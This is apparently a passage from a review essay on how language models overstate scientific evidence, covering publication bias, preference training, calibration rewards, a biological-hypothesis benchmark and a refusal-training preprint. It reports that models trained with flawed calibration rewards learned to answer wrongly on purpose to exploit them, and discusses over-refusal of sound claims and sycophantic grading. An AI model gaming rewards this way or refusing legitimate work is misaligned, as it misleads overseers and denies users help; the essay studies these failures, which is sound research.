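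No correction to the p-value would reveal this. If replaying the first agent raised its p-value tenfold, to 0.006, the result would still be significant and too small to matter. The correction also doesn't change the estimate, which tends to exaggerate the effect when an analysis is chosen for its low p-value. If Fa and Culjak had set a smallest important difference of one point for a 50-nanomole change and asked both agents to compare their intervals with it, the agents would have had to report the same conclusion.

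## Whether the bias comes from the training texts

Language models misread and overstate results in some of the ways researchers do, so they may have learned the habit from researchers' papers. McShane's conjecture that stronger models copy human mistakes more closely is one version of this idea. For the idea to be right, published research must favour significant results and strong wording, models must learn this pattern in pretraining, and the pattern must survive post-training. Researchers can test each of these claims separately.

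The bias could instead come from post-training. If the people or programs that grade answers give higher scores to confident and agreeable ones, a model could learn to overstate findings even if its training texts were balanced. Developers would then need to change the grading rather than the texts.

### What published research leaves out

Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science*, searched the abstracts of about 39 million papers from 2010 to 2025 for null statements, meaning sentences that report or predict no effect, difference or relationship. They found none in 74% of medical abstracts and 77% of social science abstracts. They call these papers "all-significant", which goes beyond what they measured, because an abstract describing a new surgical technique also has no null statement, and some papers report null results only in the main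 text.

Comparing what researchers tried with what they published gives better evidence of selection. Lee (2026), in *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing*, cites two such studies. Franco and colleagues followed US-funded social science experiments and found that researchers never wrote up roughly two-thirds of the null results. Scheel and colleagues compared ordinary psychology papers with Registered Reports, which journals agree to publish before anyone knows the results. They found positive results in 96% of the ordinary papers and 44% of the Registered Reports. Researchers may choose Registered Reports for riskier hypotheses, but that probably doesn't explain the whole gap.

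Selection also exaggerates effect sizes. Suppose many teams test a drug that truly lowers blood pressure by 2 mmHg, each with 50 patients per arm. Journals publish every trial that finds a significant benefit and a quarter of the rest. Bao and colleagues give a formula for the resulting bias:

average exaggeration = standard error × s × φ(z − c) / (1 − s × Φ(c − z))

Here z is the true effect in standard errors, c is the significance threshold, and s is the share of non-significant results that go unpublished. φ is the height of the standard normal curve at a given point, and Φ is the area under the curve to the left of that point. With a standard error of 3 mmHg, z = 0.67, c = 1.96 and s = 0.75, the exaggeration is about 1.2 mmHg, so the published trials would report an average benefit of 3.2 mmHg. With 20,000 patients per arm, nearly every trial would be significant and the bias would almost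 disappear.

The literature also contains the opposite error, dismissing effects that may be real. Bao and colleagues cite a study of 137 negative statements in the abstracts of three leading psychology journals. Only 18% correctly reported that a result was not significant. Another 23% concluded that the effect was absent in the population, and 48% described the groups in the sample as not differing. The last description is usually false, because two averages are rarely identical. Some models made the same mistake when they called survival times of 8.2 and 7.5 months "no different", which is a good reason to suspect that they learned it from their training texts.

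The evidence on strong wording is more mixed. Spin was common in the trial abstracts discussed earlier, but Peters and Chin-Yee found generalised conclusions in only 20% of their medical abstracts. Every model's summaries of those abstracts contained generalised conclusions more often than that. A model that only imitated medical abstracts would have stayed near 20%. The broader wording could come from news articles, textbooks and websites, which are also in the training data, or from post-training.

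### Null hypotheses proposed by people and models

Bao and colleagues collected 121,640 preprints (papers posted before peer review) to test whether models favor positive findings as the literature does. They used a language model to extract each paper's background, research question and hypotheses. They then gave 26 models only the background and question, and had each model propose as many hypotheses as the paper contained.

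The researchers counted hypotheses that predicted no effect. For instance, one question was how the mix of political views in people's social media feeds affects their feelings about the opposing party. The authors predicted that changing the mix for six months would make no difference. GPT-4o predicted that more opposing content would make people warmer towards the other party, and o3 predicted that the effect would depend on how partisan people were.

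Authors proposed a null hypothesis in 0.8% of papers, and nearly all the models did so in less than 0.4% of cases. In 90.6% of the papers where authors had proposed one, no model did. The gap remained on 10,000 questions from journal articles published in 2026, which the models were very unlikely to have seen in training. The rate there was about 1.0% for authors and 0% to 0.35% for the models.

The relative difference is large, but the absolute difference is about one paper in a hundred or less. That could still matter across a whole field, since proposing a null hypothesis can stop others from pursuing a dead end. But people rarely propose null hypotheses either.

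The result also doesn't fit simple inheritance, because a model that only reproduced the literature's bias would propose null hypotheses as often as the authors did, not less often. Bao and colleagues suggest that rare patterns weaken further when a model compresses its training data. The prompt may also have contributed, because it asked for "publishable" and "novel" hypotheses, and a model that has learned how rarely journals publish null results might then leave them out.

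The authors had advantages too. Some had preliminary results, and others may have settled on a hypothesis after seeing their data.

The models also differed a lot from one another. On the 10,000 questions from 2026, Gemma 3 12B proposed a null about 35 times, GPT-4.1 six times, GPT-4o twice and o1 never. These models probably learned from much of the same public text, so something else must explain part of the variation, such as private data, model size or post-training.

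### Base models and their tuned versions

Bao and colleagues tested the role of post-training by comparing three base models, which had only been pretrained, with their instruction-tuned versions. The tuned version of Qwen3-4B proposed 71% fewer null hypotheses than its base model, and the tuned Ministral-3B proposed 91% fewer, but the tuned OLMo-3-7B proposed 3% more.

The paper's conclusion that base models did not consistently propose more nulls is true but understates the result. The 91% fall for Ministral means that the base model proposed about eleven times as many nulls as the tuned one. If OLMo proposed nulls about as often as the other models, its 3% rise would be at most one extra hypothesis. The three changes average a fall of about 53%. Three pairs are too few to establish a general effect, but on balance they suggest that post-training is a cause of the bias.

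The comparison rules out the claim that post-training always suppresses null hypotheses, but post-training could still be the main cause of the bias in many models. Measuring how much the texts contribute requires comparing the base models' rates with the authors' rate. For example, if the tuned Ministral proposed nulls in 0.1% of cases, its base model would have done so in about 1.1%, roughly as often as the authors, and there would be no shortfall to attribute to the texts.

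Base models are also worse at following instructions, so they may produce some null hypotheses by accident. "Instruction-tuned" can cover several kinds of training, so the comparison can't show which one caused a fall.

### Models with extra scientific training

If scientific papers teach strong wording, extra training on them should make a model more assertive. *Does Finetuning with Scientific Data Increase Hallucinations?* (Abu Ahmad, Rauscher and colleagues, 2026) compared seven models that had extra scientific training with the general models they were built on. Its benchmark, SciFactCheck, requires a 200-word paragraph on each of 2,500 scientific concepts.

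A program scored how certain the wording sounded, from 1 to 6. The researchers also measured internal confidence as the average logarithm of the probability a model gave to each word or word fragment it wrote. Overall, the scientific models used more assertive wording (a median of 4.87 against 4.84) but had lower internal confidence (−0.154 against −0.125). Both differences were significant at the 0.001 level. Abu Ahmad and colleagues suggest that the models had learned the assertive style of scientific papers without the knowledge to support it.

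But both differences are small. The gap in wording is 0.03 points on a scale that spans five points. The internal figures correspond to a typical probability of about 86% per fragment for the scientific models and 88% for the general ones. With 40,000 paragraphs, even a trivial difference can be highly statistically significant, as with drug A.

The table shows the average for each pair, with internal confidence converted to a typical probability.

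| Scientific model (general model) | Certainty of wording: general / scientific | Probability per fragment: general / scientific |
|---|---|---|
| SciTulu-7B (Tulu-2-7B) | 4.77 / 4.82 | 85% / 80% |
| SciTulu-70B (Tulu-2-70B) | 4.79 / 4.80 | 81% / 84% |
| S1-Base-8B (Qwen3-8B) | 4.85 / 4.91 | 91% / 87% |
| S1-Base-32B (Qwen3-32B) | 4.83 / 4.85 | 86% / 90% |
| SciLitLLM1.5-7B (Qwen2.5-7B) | 4.78 / 4.75 | 89% / 84% |
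| SciLitLLM1.5-14B (Qwen2.5-14B) | 4.81 / 4.79 | 89% / 90% |
| OpenScholar-8B (Llama-3.1-8B) | 4.79 / 4.79 | 70% / 69% |

For SciTulu-70B, the difference in wording was only 0.009 points, yet it was statistically significant at the 0.001 level. The largest difference, for S1-Base-8B, was 0.06 points. That is about half a standard deviation, but only because the scores vary so little from one paragraph to the next. A reader probably wouldn't notice it.

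Only two of the seven pairs, those with S1-Base-8B and SciTulu-7B, had both more assertive wording and lower internal confidence. Internal confidence fell in all four scientific models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and rose in the three larger ones. The overall comparison also included two Llama-2 chat models that aren't in any of the pairs and had unusually high internal confidence. Leaving them out cuts the average gap in log probability from 0.031 to 0.013.

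The scientific models also differ in their training. SciLitLLM and S1-Base went through further pretraining on scientific texts before instruction tuning. SciTulu had only instruction tuning, and OpenScholar was designed to work with a search system. The two families with further pretraining are the best test of whether the bias comes from the training texts. S1-Base became slightly more assertive, while SciLitLLM became slightly less so.

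SciLitLLM's training also included general web text and three million general instructions, which could have offset any effect of the scientific papers. Abu Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that they did not control for such differences. A fairer test would give a matching model the same amount of non-scientific text and the same instruction tuning.

The measures also have limits. The wording score reflects word choice, not whether the evidence justifies it, and the prompt asked for factual claims only, which discouraged hedging. Internal confidence partly reflects how predictable a phrase is, so it can be low when a model assigns a fact high probability but splits that probability between two wordings.

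### Swapping the instruction data

Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, asked whether models' cognitive biases come from pretraining or from instruction tuning. Using a method they call cross-tuning, they tuned each of two pretrained models (OLMo-7B and T5-11B) on each of two instruction datasets (Tulu-2 and Flan). They repeated every combination three times with different random seeds and measured 32 biases.

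One of these was the framing effect, in which a choice depends on how someone describes the same facts. For example, people may prefer a treatment with a "90% survival rate" to one with a "10% mortality rate". The table shows the average scores, where 0 means no bias and 1 is the maximum.

| Pretrained model | Tuned on Tulu-2 | Tuned on Flan |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-7B | 0.52 | 0.47 |
| T5-11B | 0.13 | 0.11 |

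The framing effect depended much more on the pretrained model than on the instruction data. Across all 32 biases, the pattern was weaker. Models tuned from the same pretrained model were on average about 11% closer to one another than to the rest, compared with about 4% for models tuned on the same instruction data. Itzhak and colleagues also measured how well each grouping fit, using a silhouette score, which can be at most 1. The score was 0.104 for grouping by pretrained model and 0.028 for grouping by instruction data. The first score was statistically significant, but both are low.

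Instruction tuning still greatly affected how strong the biases were. One test measures whether a model judges a logical argument by how believable its conclusion is. T5 scored −0.03 on it before tuning and 0.50 in the original Flan-tuned version, while OLMo went from 0.04 to −0.32. When Itzhak and colleagues swapped the instruction data, OLMo's average stayed negative and T5's stayed positive. On this test, at least, pretraining seems to have set the direction of the bias, which became clear only after tuning.

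The researchers trained only a small set of added parameters, which may understate the effect instruction data can have. The original Flan-tuned T5 scored 0.44 for framing, four times their version's score. But they found the same grouping by pretrained model in fully tuned versions of Llama-2 and Mistral, so the tuning method can't fully explain the result.

"Pretraining" here also covers more than the texts. OLMo and T5 differ in size and design as well as in their pretraining texts, and the experiment can't separate the effects of these differences.

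None of the 32 biases involves p-values or the strength of written claims. Framing is probably the closest to spin, since both present the same facts in a more attractive way. Survivorship bias, looking at successes and ignoring failures, is closer to publication bias, but its average score was between 0 and 0.05 in all four combinations, so there was hardly any bias to trace. The experiment makes it plausible that a habit learned in pretraining can survive instruction tuning. But it doesn't show that overstatement is such a habit, and it didn't include preference training, which is central to the rival explanation.

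### Rewards for confident and agreeable answers

In preference training, graders compare pairs of answers, and developers train the model to produce the kind that graders prefer. This can turn a slight preference into a strong habit. Suppose graders see two equally accurate summaries and choose the more confident one 60% of the time. A standard reward model would give the confident summary a reward higher by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. In the idealised form of this training:

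new odds of a confident summary = old odds × e^(reward difference/β)

Here β controls how strongly training holds the model to its earlier behaviour. If β is 0.1 and the model originally wrote confident summaries half the time, training would raise the odds of a confident summary about 58-fold, so the model would write them 98% of the time. Real training stops short of this theoretical result, but the example shows how a model could become much more confident than both its training texts and its graders.

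This would explain why models' summaries generalise more often than the abstracts they summarise, and it would fit ChatGPT-5's preference for confident, unqualified claims. Differences between systems also support this explanation. By SmoothScore's count, Gemini Deep Research overstated its conclusions far more often than GPT-5.6 Sol did, although Google and OpenAI can train on much the same scientific literature. The two systems also search and read differently, so post-training may account for only part of the gap.

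When Bao and colleagues asked three models to rate hypotheses, the models rated nearly all of them as acceptable, while scientists gave weak ones low scores. Telling the models to use extreme scores increased the spread of their ratings by only 0.33 points on a nine-point scale. Bao and colleagues call this sycophancy, a tendency to agree, but the models also avoided the highest scores, which an agreeable judge would give often.

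Dichotomania more likely comes from the training texts than from a reward for confidence, because scientific writing constantly uses 0.05 as a threshold. A general preference for confident answers wouldn't explain why the models' answers change at that value. Many models also answered "cannot be determined" when the p-value rose from 0.049 to 0.051, which is neither confident nor especially agreeable. Post-training could still contribute if the people who write or grade example answers also treat 0.05 as a dividing line.

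The two errors may therefore have different causes. Models seem to have learned the sharp change at 0.05 from scientific writing, while their broad, confident summaries more likely come from preference training. The evidence for this is indirect, and both causes could contribute to both errors.

### Tests of the corpus explanation

Two papers from 2026 argue that models inherit publication bias, but neither tests this. In *Dead Science Walking*, Chauhan (2026) defines a "null result gap" as the share of published hypotheses that the literature presents as successful minus the share that are true. Chauhan estimates the gap for psychology at 56 percentage points (92% minus 36%). The 36% is the share of 100 psychology studies that replicated, which is only a rough guide to how many hypotheses were true.

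Chauhan then argues that AI systems amplify the gap by a factor of 1.4 when they search for papers, 1.3 when they write and 1.2 when they evaluate results, for a combined factor of 2.18. These multipliers are assumptions. Chauhan points out that lower values still produce amplification, but this is true of any three multipliers above 1. Multiplying the psychology gap by 2.18 gives 1.22, which is impossible for a difference between two probabilities, so Chauhan treats the result as an index.

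The paper identifies literature searches as a source of bias separate from the training texts. A model that searches the literature will mostly find positive results, because researchers published few others and because a query about an effect tends to match papers that found one. The model could then overstate the evidence even if its training had left it unbiased, and changing the training texts would not fix this.

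Lee proposes asking models to forecast the outcomes of 200 to 500 completed clinical trials from the information available when the trials started. If 40% of the trials succeeded and a model's forecasts averaged 60%, the model would be too optimistic. One of Lee's main measures, the area under the ROC curve, can't detect this, because it measures only how well the forecasts rank successes above failures. The trials should also have ended after the model's training cutoff, because otherwise the training data may have included their results. Even then, the optimism could come from post-training rather than the training texts.

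Lee's proposal to compare medical fields is better suited to finding the cause. Researchers would measure publication bias in each field by comparing the share of positive results in papers with the share in trial registries, then check whether models make larger errors where the bias is worse. A general reward for confidence should affect all fields about equally, so it would not produce this pattern. Fields also differ in other ways, such as how hard their trials are to predict, and these differences could still confound the result.

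None of these studies changes the training texts while keeping everything else the same. An experiment could do this by continuing to pretrain copies of one base model on four versions of the same scientific literature. Two versions would keep the published mix of results, and two would add enough unpublished null results to match trial registries. Within each pair, one would keep the original wording, and the other would have claims rewritten to match their evidence and state their effect sizes. Each model would then go through two kinds of preference training, one rewarding confident answers and the other rewarding accurate ones.

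Researchers could then repeat the tests with p-values of 0.049 and 0.051 and check the models' summaries for overstatement and missing effect sizes. If the texts cause the bias, models trained on different versions of them should still differ after identical preference training. If the rewards cause it, the models should differ mainly by the kind of preference training they received. The texts could also cause one error and the rewards another.

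Each combination would need several training runs, because testing a single run on thousands of questions doesn't measure how much results vary between runs. If a language model rewrote the texts without checks, it could introduce overstatement into the versions meant to be free of it. The researchers should also decide in advance how large a difference would matter, because a very small difference can be highly significant, like the 0.009 points SciFactCheck found.

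## Training experiments with known answers or an automatic judge

Developers can train a model not to overstate evidence without knowing where the habit came from, but they need a way to grade its answers. They can ask it to forecast the result of a completed experiment, then compare the forecast with the recorded result. Where no such result exists, another model can judge the answer. In 2026, researchers tried the first approach on biological hypotheses and the second on causal claims.

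### A reward for honest probabilities

Suppose a model states a probability p that an experiment will support a hypothesis. The outcome is 1 if it does and 0 if it doesn't. A developer can then give the model:

reward = 1 − (p − outcome)²

The squared part is a cost called the Brier score. If the true probability is q, the average cost is:

q × (1 − p)² + (1 − q) × p² = q(1 − q) + (p − q)²

The model's answer doesn't affect the first term on the right, and the second is zero only when p equals q, so the average penalty is lowest when the model gives the true probability. If q is 0.6, the average penalty is 0.24 for an answer of 0.6 and 0.33 for an answer of 0.9 or 0.3. A reward that is highest on average when the model gives the true probability is called a *proper scoring rule*.

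Some reasonable-looking rewards lack this property. Suppose the penalty were the plain distance between p and the outcome. When the true probability is 0.6, stating 0.6 would bring an average penalty of 0.48, while stating 1 would bring only 0.40. A model trained this way would learn to claim certainty about anything it thought more likely than not.

The Brier score, where lower is better, also rewards knowledge. A forecaster who knows only that half of all hypotheses are true should say 50% every time, scoring an average of 0.25. One who can sort the same hypotheses into likely ones (80%) and unlikely ones (20%) averages 0.16. Both are perfectly calibrated, but only the second has any discrimination.

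The reward has a loophole when a model forecasts whether its own answer is right. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) point out in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration* that the model can deliberately answer wrongly and state a confidence near zero, which incurs almost no penalty. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) had already closed the loophole in *Beyond Binary Rewards* by adding a point for a correct answer. A model that is right with probability q, and states q as its confidence, then scores q² on average, while a deliberate mistake scores at most zero. They found that ordinary right-or-wrong rewards made calibration worse, while the combined reward improved it, even on unfamiliar kinds of question, and the models stayed accurate.

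If the Brier part of the reward counts twice as much as the correctness part, a model with a 30% chance of being right expects to earn 0.3 − 2 × 0.21, or −0.12, so it would do better to be wrong on purpose. When Tan and colleagues trained models with flawed rewards, some of the models learned to exploit the flaws.

Tan and colleagues also describe proper scoring rules that penalize overconfidence more than underconfidence. One gives a score of c for a right answer and c + ln(1 − c) for a wrong one, where c is the stated confidence. If the true probability is 0.6, stating 0.9 lowers the expected score by 0.25 compared with stating 0.6, while stating 0.3 lowers it by only 0.08. The Brier score penalizes both errors equally, by 0.09. Under Tan and colleagues' rule, stating the true probability still gives the best expected score, but a model that can't estimate it exactly has a reason to err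 low. This might suit a developer worried about inflated claims, though a regulator looking for signs of harm could want the opposite.

### A benchmark of biological hypotheses

*Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (Igoe, Grand and colleagues, 2026) used proper scoring rules to train models on scientific evidence. Its benchmark, EDB-Bio, has 96,000 hypotheses for training and 6,000 for testing. The models can't use the loophole because they forecast the results of other people's experiments.

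The hypotheses come in equal numbers from three kinds of data, each with its own rule for deciding whether the recorded result supports a hypothesis.

| Data | Typical hypothesis | Requirements for "supported" |
|---|---|---|
| Drug responses | A drug raises a gene's activity in a certain line of cancer cells | Adjusted p-value below 0.05, and a change in the stated direction of more than 41% up or 29% down |
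| CRISPR experiments, which disable genes | A certain line of cancer cells needs a gene in order to grow | At least half the effect of disabling a typical essential gene, and at least a 50% probability that the cells need this one |
| Genetic associations | A genetic variant raises a trait in people | Effect in the stated direction, and a p-value below 5 in 100 million |

The model gets up to 16 results, some closely related to the hypothesis and some irrelevant, but never the result it has to forecast. One hypothesis was that the cancer drug encorafenib raises the activity of the gene LINC00342 in a line of stomach cancer cells. The evidence included experiments in which the drug lowered the gene's activity by 28% in lung cells and raised it by 45% in skin cells. The recorded result supported the hypothesis.

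Igoe and colleagues started with Qwen3-30B, an open model from Alibaba, and trained three versions called Ibis0. The first states a probability immediately, and the second reasons in writing before stating one. Both learned from the Brier reward. The third, the classifier, outputs a single number instead of text and learned from a different proper scoring rule. They compared all three with Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which had no training on the task.

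### Results before and after training

In the table below, calibration error is the average gap between the probability a model states and how often hypotheses given that probability were supported. Discrimination is the chance that a model gives a supported hypothesis a higher probability than an unsupported one, so random guessing scores 0.5.

| Model | Brier score (lower is better) | Calibration error (lower is better) | Discrimination (higher is better) |
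|---|---|---|---|
| Always saying 50% | 0.250 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Qwen3, immediate answer | 0.334 | 0.310 | 0.66 |
| Qwen3, with reasoning | 0.297 | 0.270 | 0.70 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.288 | 0.260 | 0.74 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.277 | 0.239 | 0.75 |
| Ibis0, with reasoning | 0.207 | 0.033 | 0.73 |
| Ibis0, immediate answer | 0.193 | 0.032 | 0.77 |
| Ibis0, classifier | 0.177 | 0.066 | 0.82 |

The two frontier models' Brier scores were significantly worse than the score from always saying 50%, though Igoe and colleagues describe them as not significantly better. Both models still ranked the hypotheses fairly well, so their forecasts contained useful information, but the probabilities were miscalibrated.

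A simple correction recovers much of what they lost. Igoe and colleagues adjusted every model's probabilities with a two-parameter formula fitted to known outcomes in each field. Claude Opus 5's Brier score improved from 0.277 to 0.200 and GPT-5.6 Sol's from 0.288 to 0.206, while the classifier's barely changed, from 0.177 to 0.171. About 70% of the gap between Claude Opus 5 and the classifier therefore came from the scale of the probabilities. After the correction, Claude Opus 5 was slightly ahead of the reasoning version of Ibis0. But the formula needs known outcomes from the same field, so it can't be used in a new one.

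Much of the remaining skill may be statistical rather than biological. Igoe and colleagues also trained a small conventional program on the drug-response data, using only numbers and no drug, gene or cell names. Its Brier score was 0.221, compared with 0.206 for the classifier and 0.217 for the reasoning version of Ibis0. The program thus achieved about two-thirds of the classifier's improvement over always predicting 50%.

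### Probabilities that were too low

Igoe and colleagues call the frontier models underconfident because the models' probabilities were too low on average. Yet by SmoothScore's count, GPT-5.6 Sol overstated about a quarter of its conclusions in long research reports. A model could give probabilities that are too low and still overstate its conclusions in prose, but the low probabilities may instead reflect how Igoe and colleagues built the test.

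They arranged for half the hypotheses in each field to be supported. In the original data, only about 9% of drug-response measurements and 10% of pairings of a gene with a cell line meet the requirements. If a model expects 9% of hypotheses to hold and then sees evidence that should multiply the odds by five, it should assign a probability of 33%. If half the hypotheses hold, the same evidence justifies 83%. A model that weighed the evidence perfectly but assumed the rate in the original data would therefore look badly underconfident on this test.

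The results for each field fit this explanation. Claude Opus 5's calibration error was 0.33 for drug responses and 0.31 for CRISPR experiments, but only 0.08 for genetic associations, which come from a catalogue made up mostly of significant results. But the explanation may be incomplete, because telling models to start from 50% improved their calibration only modestly and made their rankings worse.

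The same arithmetic could be a problem for Ibis0, which was trained on data in which half of the hypotheses were true. If a researcher used it to screen hypotheses of which 9% were true, it might give a probability of 83% when the correct figure was 33%. Training a model to correct underconfidence on a balanced test could therefore make it overconfident in ordinary use. Igoe and colleagues tested Ibis0 only on balanced sets.

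### Overreaction to single results

Igoe and colleagues also showed the models the evidence one result at a time and measured how much each result changed a model's odds. When a result makes a model multiply its odds by ten, the real odds of support should be ten times as high as after a result that doesn't change the model's odds. By their estimates, the real odds were only about 1.3 times as high for Qwen3 without reasoning, 2.6 times for the classifier and 7.8 times for the version of Ibis0 that answers immediately. The frontier models were between 1.3 and 7.8. So a model can start with probabilities that are too low and still change them too much in response to each new result.

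Some of this measured overreaction is just random variation, because a model that answers in words gives slightly different probabilities each time and the researchers used only one answer per step. The classifier always gives the same answer to the same prompt, so random variation can't explain its overreaction. It also had the best Brier score, so a model can forecast well overall and still overreact to each study. That matters to someone who shows a model one new paper and asks how much it changes the overall conclusion.

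The classifier was also inconsistent. A strong result shifted its odds more if it came first than if it came later. When Igoe and colleagues gave it one supporting result and one equally strong opposing result, its odds differed by a factor of about 2.6 from the odds implied by its responses to each result alone. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the factor was about 1.06.

They also used the classifier to choose which experiment to look at next. The first experiment it chose yielded 2.5 times as much information as the first one chosen by the best frontier model. But the classifier also measured the information, so the comparison is biased towards its choices. The forecasts approached the truth only slightly faster with this method than when Claude Opus 5 chose the experiments.

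### Weight given to indirect evidence

Specialists in bioinformatics had ranked the types of evidence by relevance. For drug responses, they put the same drug's effect on the same gene in other cells at the top. They put a summary of how strongly the drug had affected all genes in the target cells near the bottom. By this ranking, every model except Ibis0 gave the summary too much weight, and Claude Opus 5 favoured it over specific measurements of the gene. With the genetic data, all the models gave more weight to the same variant's links with other traits than to links between the same trait and other variants in the same gene.

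Igoe and colleagues acknowledge that the ranking could be wrong, and in places it probably is. A drug that alters thousands of genes in a cell line is more likely to alter any particular gene, so the summary is relevant, although it can't show in which direction that gene will change.

The specialists also ranked drugs with the same mechanism second, but all the models gave them little weight. This may be sensible, judging by one of the benchmark's examples. It labels the malaria drug artesunate as having the same mechanism as belumosudil, a treatment for a complication of transplants, because the database lists both as "inhibitor/antagonist", a category that covers a huge range of drugs.

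### Transfer to an unseen field

To test whether the training would carry over, Igoe and colleagues trained classifiers on two fields and tested them on the third. The table gives Brier scores.

| Test field | Untrained Qwen3 | Trained on the other two fields | Trained on all three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug responses | 0.363 | 0.254 | 0.206 |
| CRISPR experiments | 0.286 | 0.234 | 0.171 |
| Genetic associations | 0.351 | 0.299 | 0.154 |

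The classifiers kept 58% to 86% of the improvement in calibration but essentially none of the improvement in discrimination. In two of the three fields, they did no better than always predicting 50%.

Igoe and colleagues acknowledge that calibration may have transferred because half the hypotheses were true in every field. A classifier could learn from two fields that its probabilities should average about 50% and apply that to the third. Testing on a field where only a tenth of the hypotheses were true would show whether the classifier had learned anything more general.

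Prior knowledge also explains much of the high scores on genetic data. Before seeing any evidence, the classifier trained on all three fields gave the correct answer an average probability of 73%, and the evidence added only 5 percentage points. For CRISPR experiments, it started near 50% and gained 18 points. People tend to inherit neighbouring variants together, so a training result about one can almost reveal the answer for another. The researchers did not filter out such pairs.

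In addition, 53% of the genetic test results had appeared as evidence in the training data. Removing the overlapping questions from all three fields changed Ibis0's average Brier scores by no more than 0.005, so this direct overlap seems to have had little effect.

### What the labels reward

A proper scoring rule trains a model to give its true probability for each label, whatever the label means. The table applies three possible labelling rules to the blood-pressure drugs, for which the smallest important difference was 2 mmHg.

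| Trial | Significant benefit? | Significant, with an observed benefit of at least 2 mmHg? | 95% interval compared with 2 mmHg |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug A | Yes | No | Unimportant |
| Drug B | No | No | Unclear |
| Drug C | Yes | Yes | Important |
| Drug D | No | No | Unimportant |
| 3 mmHg, 500 patients per arm | Yes | Yes | Unclear |

EDB-Bio's genetic labels follow the first rule. One association in the benchmark's evidence links a variant to type 2 diabetes with an odds ratio of 1.04 and a p-value of 5 in a billion, from a study of 898,130 people. For someone with a 10% risk, that odds ratio would mean a risk of about 10.4%. A hypothesis with this result would count as supported. If a study a quarter of the size had found the same odds ratio, the p-value would have been about 0.003 and the hypothesis would have counted as unsupported. A model trained on these labels therefore learns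 to predict statistical significance rather than practical importance.

A small genetic effect can still matter for other reasons. This variant is in the gene for a hormone receptor that the diabetes drug tirzepatide activates, so even a weak association could interest drug developers. But the label doesn't reflect that kind of importance either.

The drug-response and CRISPR labels are better because they require a minimum effect. They work roughly like the second rule, under which drug A no longer passes. But drugs B and D get the same label, so a model learns to give a low probability both when there is probably no important effect and when the experiment will probably be unclear. The labels are also based on the observed effect, which may be larger than the true one. And a single cutoff for thousands of genes doesn't account for what each gene does, even though a 41% change might be harmless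 in one and serious in another.

Some drugs changed a gene's activity by a small but statistically significant amount, as drug A did with blood pressure. Igoe and colleagues grouped these results with the unclear ones and did not report how well the models handled them, though that test would have been especially useful here.

In one example, Ibis0 had to estimate the probability that belumosudil lowers a gene's activity in bowel cancer cells. In other cells, the drug had raised it by 78% in one experiment and by 11% in another, both statistically significant. Ibis0's reasoning described the second increase as slight, but then repeatedly cited the two together as a pattern. Its final answer, 20%, was sensible, since the drug turned out to raise the gene's activity in the bowel cells too. But Ibis0 gave the 11% increase much the same weight as the 78% one, even though it was too small to count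 under the benchmark's own rule.

The third rule in the table would be a better basis for training, because it separates unimportant effects from unclear results. A model could state a probability for each of the three labels, and a version of the Brier score would still reward honest probabilities. The model could instead forecast the size of the effect, and users could compare the forecast with the threshold their decision requires. Either way, someone has to decide how large an effect must be to matter, and experimental databases seldom record this. Developers would have to get thresholds from experts or reward answers that meet criteria experts have written.

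### Refusing to act on unsupported claims

*Trainable Boundary-Keeping Where No Formal Answer Exists* (Yin, 2026), a single-author preprint, describes training a model to recognise when evidence is too weak to support a causal claim. Each test prompt presented an analysis with a statistical flaw, such as a confounder or a low survey response rate, and told the model to act on that analysis. For example, a prompt might say that members of a shop's loyalty scheme spend more than other customers and ask for a plan to expand the scheme, although big spenders may simply be more likely to join.

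Yin compared four models:

- Qwen2.5-14B without further training
- a model of the same size with general training in reasoning
- Qwen2.5-14B after training on 1,063 example answers, followed by rewards from an automatic judge
- a control that went through the same two stages, but with the example answers shuffled so that they no longer matched the prompts.

| Model | Correct refusals when told to act | Correct refusals when asked to evaluate the claim | False refusals of sound claims |
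|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 25% | 75–85% | 8.9% |
| General reasoning | 10% | 60–75% | 28.5% |
| Trained to refuse | 100% | 100% | 1.1% |
| Shuffled control | 5% | 7.5% | 91.1% |

The untrained model could usually spot a flaw when asked to look for one, but it refused only a quarter of the time when told to act. Training closed this gap between spotting flaws and refusing to act. The untrained model's behaviour resembles the earlier finding that models can recognise spin and still be influenced by it.

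The last column matters because a model could get a perfect score on flawed claims by refusing everything. Over-refusal is a common risk when developers reward caution, and even a fairly low rate can do a lot of harm if most claims are sound. Suppose 100 of 1,000 claims are flawed. At the rates in the table, the untrained model would refuse 25 of the flawed claims and about 80 of the 900 sound ones. The trained model would refuse all 100 flawed claims and about 10 sound ones.

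Such training can teach a model to reject claims without teaching it what is wrong with them, as happened with the shuffled control. The control refused 91% of the sound claims, and hardly any of its answers to flawed claims counted as correct refusals.

### How much of the improvement came from rewards

The preprint presents the experiment as a study of reward training, but all the improvement Yin could measure came from the examples. After training on the examples alone, the model already refused correctly in all 40 of the answers Yin had rated, so the rewards could not improve its score. The shuffled control supports this. Yin shuffled only the example answers, so the reward stage still encouraged the right behaviour for each prompt, but 60 steps of that training did not undo the harm from the shuffled examples.

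The automatic judge would also have been a poor guide on its own. It marked 56% of the shuffled control's answers to flawed claims as correct, while the raters whose scores appear in the table's first two columns marked 5% as correct. Yin still relied on the judge for the false refusals. When raters rechecked 18 of the trained model's answers to sound claims, including all three that the judge had marked as false refusals, they found no false refusals in one session and one in the other.

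Those raters were language models too, and Yin did not record which ones. The ratings from the two sessions matched on all 160 answers to the prompts that told the models to act. The cases may have been clear, or the raters may have made the same mistakes. No human expert checked the answers.

The 100% result is also less certain than Yin's 95% interval of 91% to 100% implies. That interval treats the 40 answers as independent tasks, but they came from repeated runs of only eight prompt templates. If each template counts once, the same formula gives an interval of 68% to 100%. Even 68% is far above the untrained model's 25%, but the training examples came from the same families of tasks as the test questions, and Yin did not document whether any of those questions had appeared in training.

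The trained model may therefore have learned to recognise a few familiar flaws. When it refused, it always named the right flaw, but it almost never checked numbers or calculations. In a separate test on problems with definite answers, the training made the model much more likely to say that it lacked information but no better at solving the problems. Judging practical importance requires comparing numbers, such as an effect of 0.5 mmHg with a threshold of 2 mmHg, and the model did not learn to do this from the training.

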